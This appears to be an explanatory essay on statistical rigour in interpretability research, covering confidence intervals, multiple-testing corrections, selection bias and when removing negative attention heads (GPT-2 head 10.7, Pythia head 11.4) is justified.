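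These figures are means over 116 pairs of prompts, so we can estimate the variation between pairs from their 95% intervals. Each interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean, and the standard error is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation and $n$ the number of pairs. This gives a standard deviation of about 78 percentage points for head 11.4 and 8 for head 14.3. If the scores followed a bell curve, head 11.4 would have supported the right answer on about 39% of pairs and head 14.3 on about 14%. The true shares could be quite different, because each score is a ratio and a small denominator can produce extreme values. A plot of the individual scores would show whether head 11.4 opposes the answer on most pairs or very strongly on a few.

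Wang calculated the intervals with a bootstrap. This method draws 116 pairs at random from the original 116, allowing repeats, and recalculates the mean. After 10,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the means form the interval.

A bootstrap over prompts gives too narrow an interval if many prompts are near copies of each other. When each template supplies $m$ prompts and the scores within a template have a correlation of $r$, the $n$ prompts carry about as much information as

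$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With 1,500 prompts from 15 templates and a correlation of 0.1, that is only about 138. Resampling whole templates instead of individual prompts takes the correlation into account, although 15 templates are few for this purpose.

### Testing hundreds of heads

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a BERT language model whose weights were random. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, several activation patterns in the untrained model appeared to track whether a review was positive.

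A head can also look negative by chance. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any real effect on a task, about seven would test as significant at the usual 5% level, and three or four of those would be negative. The Bonferroni correction reduces these false positives by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 heads, a score must be at least about 4.1 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of 1.96.

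Wang used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the heads reported. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

Wang set $q$ to 0.10, so on average up to a tenth of the accepted heads could be false findings.

A trained head almost never has an average effect of exactly zero, so with enough prompts, nearly every head would pass any of these tests. Correction doesn't help with this problem, but Wang's requirement that a canceller score −0.05 or below does, because it sets a minimum size as well as a level of certainty.

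*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing results with a version of the experiment that has nothing to find, such as one with shuffled labels. For DLA, this requires no new runs, because swapping the right and wrong answers on a prompt reverses the sign of every head's contribution to the logit difference. A researcher can swap the answers on a random half of the prompts, record the most negative mean among all the heads, and repeat this many times. If the real experiment's most negative head is more negative than 95% of these values, chance is an unlikely explanation. This comparison already accounts for the number of heads and the correlations between them. It assumes that each answer is right equally often; otherwise, a head with a fixed preference for one answer would pass the test.

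### Why the most negative head looks worse than it is

Even a correct interval is misleading for a head that the researcher picked because its score was extreme. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads with no true effect, and each score has a standard error of 0.1. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest score will on average be 3.24 standard errors below zero, or about −0.32. The ordinary 95% interval for that score runs from −0.52 to −0.12, which excludes zero even though the head has no true effect. The same head's expected score on new prompts is zero.

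Heads with real effects also look more extreme than they are. If true effects vary between heads around zero with standard deviation $\tau$, and measurement adds an error with standard deviation $s$, the expected true effect of a head that scored $x$ is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,x$$

When $\tau$ and $s$ are both 0.1, half of the score is error on average. The most negative of 1,000 heads would score about −0.46, but its expected score on new prompts would be only −0.23.

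The −22.1% figure for head 11.4 may be somewhat exaggerated because it was measured on the same prompts used to identify the head's role. The remedy is to choose heads on one set of prompts and report their effects on another, as Wang did for the accuracy gains. If the new prompts are built from the same templates, however, they guard only against chance, because a head that responds to an oddity of the template will look just as negative on them.

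### Uncertainty from the choice of method

A bootstrap over prompts also misses the uncertainty from the researcher's decisions. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured this uncertainty for circuits on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Mahale varied seven settings, including the discovery method, the ablation, the measure and the random seed that picks the prompts. Every option came from published code. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then summarized each circuit in a short standard statement of its size and dominant layers.

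Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour is mainly in the early layers, and the second most common was that it is mainly in the late layers. Fixing the measure reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. Fixing the seed reduced it by only 0.09 percentage points, so an interval based on resampled prompts would have captured almost none of it.

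The 73.2% partly reflects differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, the disagreement was 27.1%. Circuits of a given size also agreed with each other more than random ones did, so the agreement was not just chance. The study covers one task in one small model, and it concerns where a behaviour takes place, not the sign of a head. It still suggests a simple check for negative heads, which is to calculate the score with several reasonable measures and baselines and report every sign. Three measures and three baselines give nine scores, and a head negative in all nine is a much better candidate than one negative in five.

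### The tests applied to two heads

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small and head 11.4 in Pythia-410M both contribute negatively to the correct answer on the tasks where researchers first noticed them. The evidence about the two heads is very uneven.

| Test | Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small | Head 11.4 in Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Other readouts and baselines | Negative on the names task by logit difference, and in most tests by probability | Negative on both digit tasks by DLA and by restoring its direct effect |
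| Loss on broad text | Rises after removal | Not measured |
| Model right and model wrong | Lowers right and wrong copies, with a net benefit | Not separated |
| Earlier parts ablated | Opposes the answer less | Not measured for this head |
| Other tasks | Opposes the right answer on repeated sequences | Slightly supports antonyms, almost no effect on capitals |

If average loss on web text is the standard, the loss result rules out a fault in head 10.7. The head responds to the name movers and lowers the scores of words that earlier parts predict, so a counterweight to copying is the best explanation. It also improves calibration, but existing results don't show how much of its benefit a single temperature could replace. Clean-up is a poor explanation because the head's output depends so closely on the predicted word.

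It is unclear whether head 11.4 is faulty or a counterweight. Removing the group of cancellers that includes it improves accuracy on the digit tasks, but Wang didn't report the accuracy gain from removing this head alone. On antonyms, removing the head lowered the right answer's logit by 0.069, with an interval from 0.028 to 0.109. This is evidence that the head has some use outside the digit tasks, but the effect is tiny beside the 1.56 drop from removing the whole group. Most of the group's value for antonyms must come from the other heads or from the heads' combined effect.

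Removing the writers, the heads that support the right label, barely changed the effect of the cancellers as a group. This is almost no evidence about head 11.4, because only one of the eight writers on the hierarchical task, head 10.9, is in an earlier layer, and none is on the modular task. A head can't respond to components in its own layer or later ones, so removing the other writers couldn't have changed head 11.4's output. A proper test would ablate the layers before head 11.4, one at a time, and check whether its negative contribution to the right label shrinks.

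The missing loss measurement would be easy to make on text like Pythia's training data, given enough of it. If the change in per-token loss from removing the head had a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, 40,000 independent tokens would give a standard error of 0.001 nats for the mean change. Tokens from the same document aren't independent, so the researcher would need more and should resample whole documents. A clear rise in loss after removal would rule out a fault by the standard in the table. A fall would make head 11.4 the best-documented candidate for a fault among individual heads in language models.

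### Does copy suppression meet published standards?

Head 10.7 is one of the few components whose description others have graded against a formal standard. *Case Study*, an undated page on the Mechanistic Validity website, rates the evidence for copy suppression on more than two dozen criteria and judges it "causally suggestive" overall, approaching "mechanistically supported". The claim does well because its predictions could fail and because the head's weights match its behaviour. It does worse on reliability, because the copy suppression paper gives no confidence intervals, and on ruling out alternative explanations, because the head might be doing something more general that happens to suppress copies.

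Some of these grades are too harsh. *Case Study* lists other models as untested, but McDougall and colleagues found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and, more weakly, in Pythia. *Case Study* also lists as untested whether a stronger copying signal produces stronger suppression. Ahmad and colleagues have since tested this on the Mary-and-John task by varying the name movers gradually, and head 10.7 responded almost in proportion.

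The grade for specificity looks too generous. *Case Study* credits McDougall and colleagues with showing that removing the head increases wrong repetitions while leaving the model's general performance almost unchanged. But they measured changes in loss and output probabilities, not a rate of repetition errors. Their sample, in which 80% of cases were copy suppression, came from the tokens where the head helped most. That sample supports the claim about repetitions but doesn't test whether general performance stays almost unchanged.

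The account of how the head finds its target also has a gap that *Case Study* does not discuss. McDougall and colleagues replaced what the head reads at a word's position with an idealised vector for that word alone. On the tokens where the head helps most, its attention to its two most-attended words averaged 0.21 before the replacement and typically fell by 0.09 after it. The analysis of the weights therefore identifies the right words but misses part of why the head attends to them.

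Researchers don't know when head 10.7 allows copying, or whether it forms after the induction heads. They could amplify the head to see whether the model then repeats words too rarely. To judge whether the head is a fault, they most need an uncertainty interval on the rise in loss, which would take very little computation.

### What the 2026 audits ask for

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. They ask authors to do five things:

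1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section.
4. For each core assumption, test it, vary it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

They found no section of this kind in ten papers, including Wang and colleagues' study of the Mary-and-John task, or in a further 30. The result for those 30 is weak evidence because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the venue, not the main text, where such a section would appear. The two coders also often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions.

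The proposal is still useful for negative heads. Calling head 10.7 beneficial assumes that its average output is a neutral substitute, that web text represents the inputs that matter, and that the rise in loss isn't mostly disruption from removing a part that the others had adapted to. Repeating the measurement with the head's outputs from other texts in place of the average would test the first assumption. Briefly fine-tuning the model after removing the head would test the last. If the loss quickly returned to normal, the head would be useful to the existing model but easy to replace.

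*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) calls for shared guidelines and illustrates them with an imaginary audit. A hospital wants to use a model that flags possible heart attacks, and a study has identified the components responsible by how much they raise the probability of the label "urgent". The auditors rescore the components using the logit of "urgent" minus the logit of "non urgent". Some of the components the study identified as important now have almost no effect, and others have negative scores. The auditors reject the study's main claim.

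The concern is justified, but the logit difference isn't automatically the correct measure. A component can raise the probability of "urgent" by suppressing tokens that are neither label, which the logit difference doesn't measure. That effect matters if the hospital acts when the probability passes a threshold. If the hospital compares only the two labels, the logit difference is the better measure.

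Lan and colleagues end their general checklist with a step to look for negative or redundant components, but they don't explain how to interpret them. One of their example criteria for circuits could do harm here, because it removes components that aren't necessary for performance, and a counterweight always fails that test on a task where it lowers the score.

Quirke asks for more evidence before giving a head a role. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing one set of heads damaged answers to questions about clock times, and restoring the leading head's activation repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head. This was consistent with the head carrying the instruction to add or subtract, but a control showed that it carried something broader. Moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21 nats, while a control activation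 that carried the same operation as the target prompt raised it by 1.34. Roles such as "canceller" need similar controls, because without them a head that opposes every label it reads would look the same as one that opposes only the correct label.

### When is it reasonable to remove a head?

Removing a head from a model requires more evidence than a negative score, but not a complete explanation of the head. First, removal must improve performance on prompts that were not used to choose the head and are worded differently from those that were. Performance should also improve for each possible answer separately, to rule out a mere shift towards the more common one.

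The editor should then check calibration, since accuracy can improve while the probabilities become much worse. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on a two-way choice and gives its answers a probability of 90%, for an average loss of 0.33 nats. Removing a head raises accuracy to 91% but also raises the probability to 99.75%. The loss increases to 0.54 because the model now gives its wrong answers such a high probability. This needn't rule out the edit, since dividing the logits by about 2.6 would lower the probability to 91% and the loss to 0.30, below the original. If no temperature brings the loss back to its original level, the head was doing something more specific than lowering confidence overall and should stay.

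Testing an edit on unrelated tasks requires a stricter standard than finding no significant drop in accuracy. If an edit corrects 25 of 500 answers and makes 25 others wrong, measured accuracy stays the same. The 95% interval for the change still runs from about −2.8 to +2.8 percentage points, so the edit could be lowering accuracy by two points. A safer rule is to decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, and to go ahead only if the interval includes no larger loss.

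The check should also include the worst result among the other tasks, because an average can hide serious damage to one of them. To select heads, Quirke subtracts the greatest damage to any other task from the damage to the target task. For the clock-time heads, this gives 1.88 − 0.49 = 1.39 nats. Even this method yielded no set of heads with a cleanly selective effect in five of the 18 model-task combinations.

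For an edit meant to improve a task, the equivalent score is the gain on that task minus the largest loss elsewhere. Turning down heads in CLIP improved photograph matching by 2.6 percentage points but worsened results on images of code by 7.4 points, for a score of −4.8. That edit is reasonable in a system that handles only photographs. Removing Wang's hierarchical cancellers from Pythia-410M also fails, because it hurt performance on antonyms far more than it helped on the digit task. Someone who wants both abilities could switch the heads off only for digit-task prompts, provided the system can recognise those prompts reliably.
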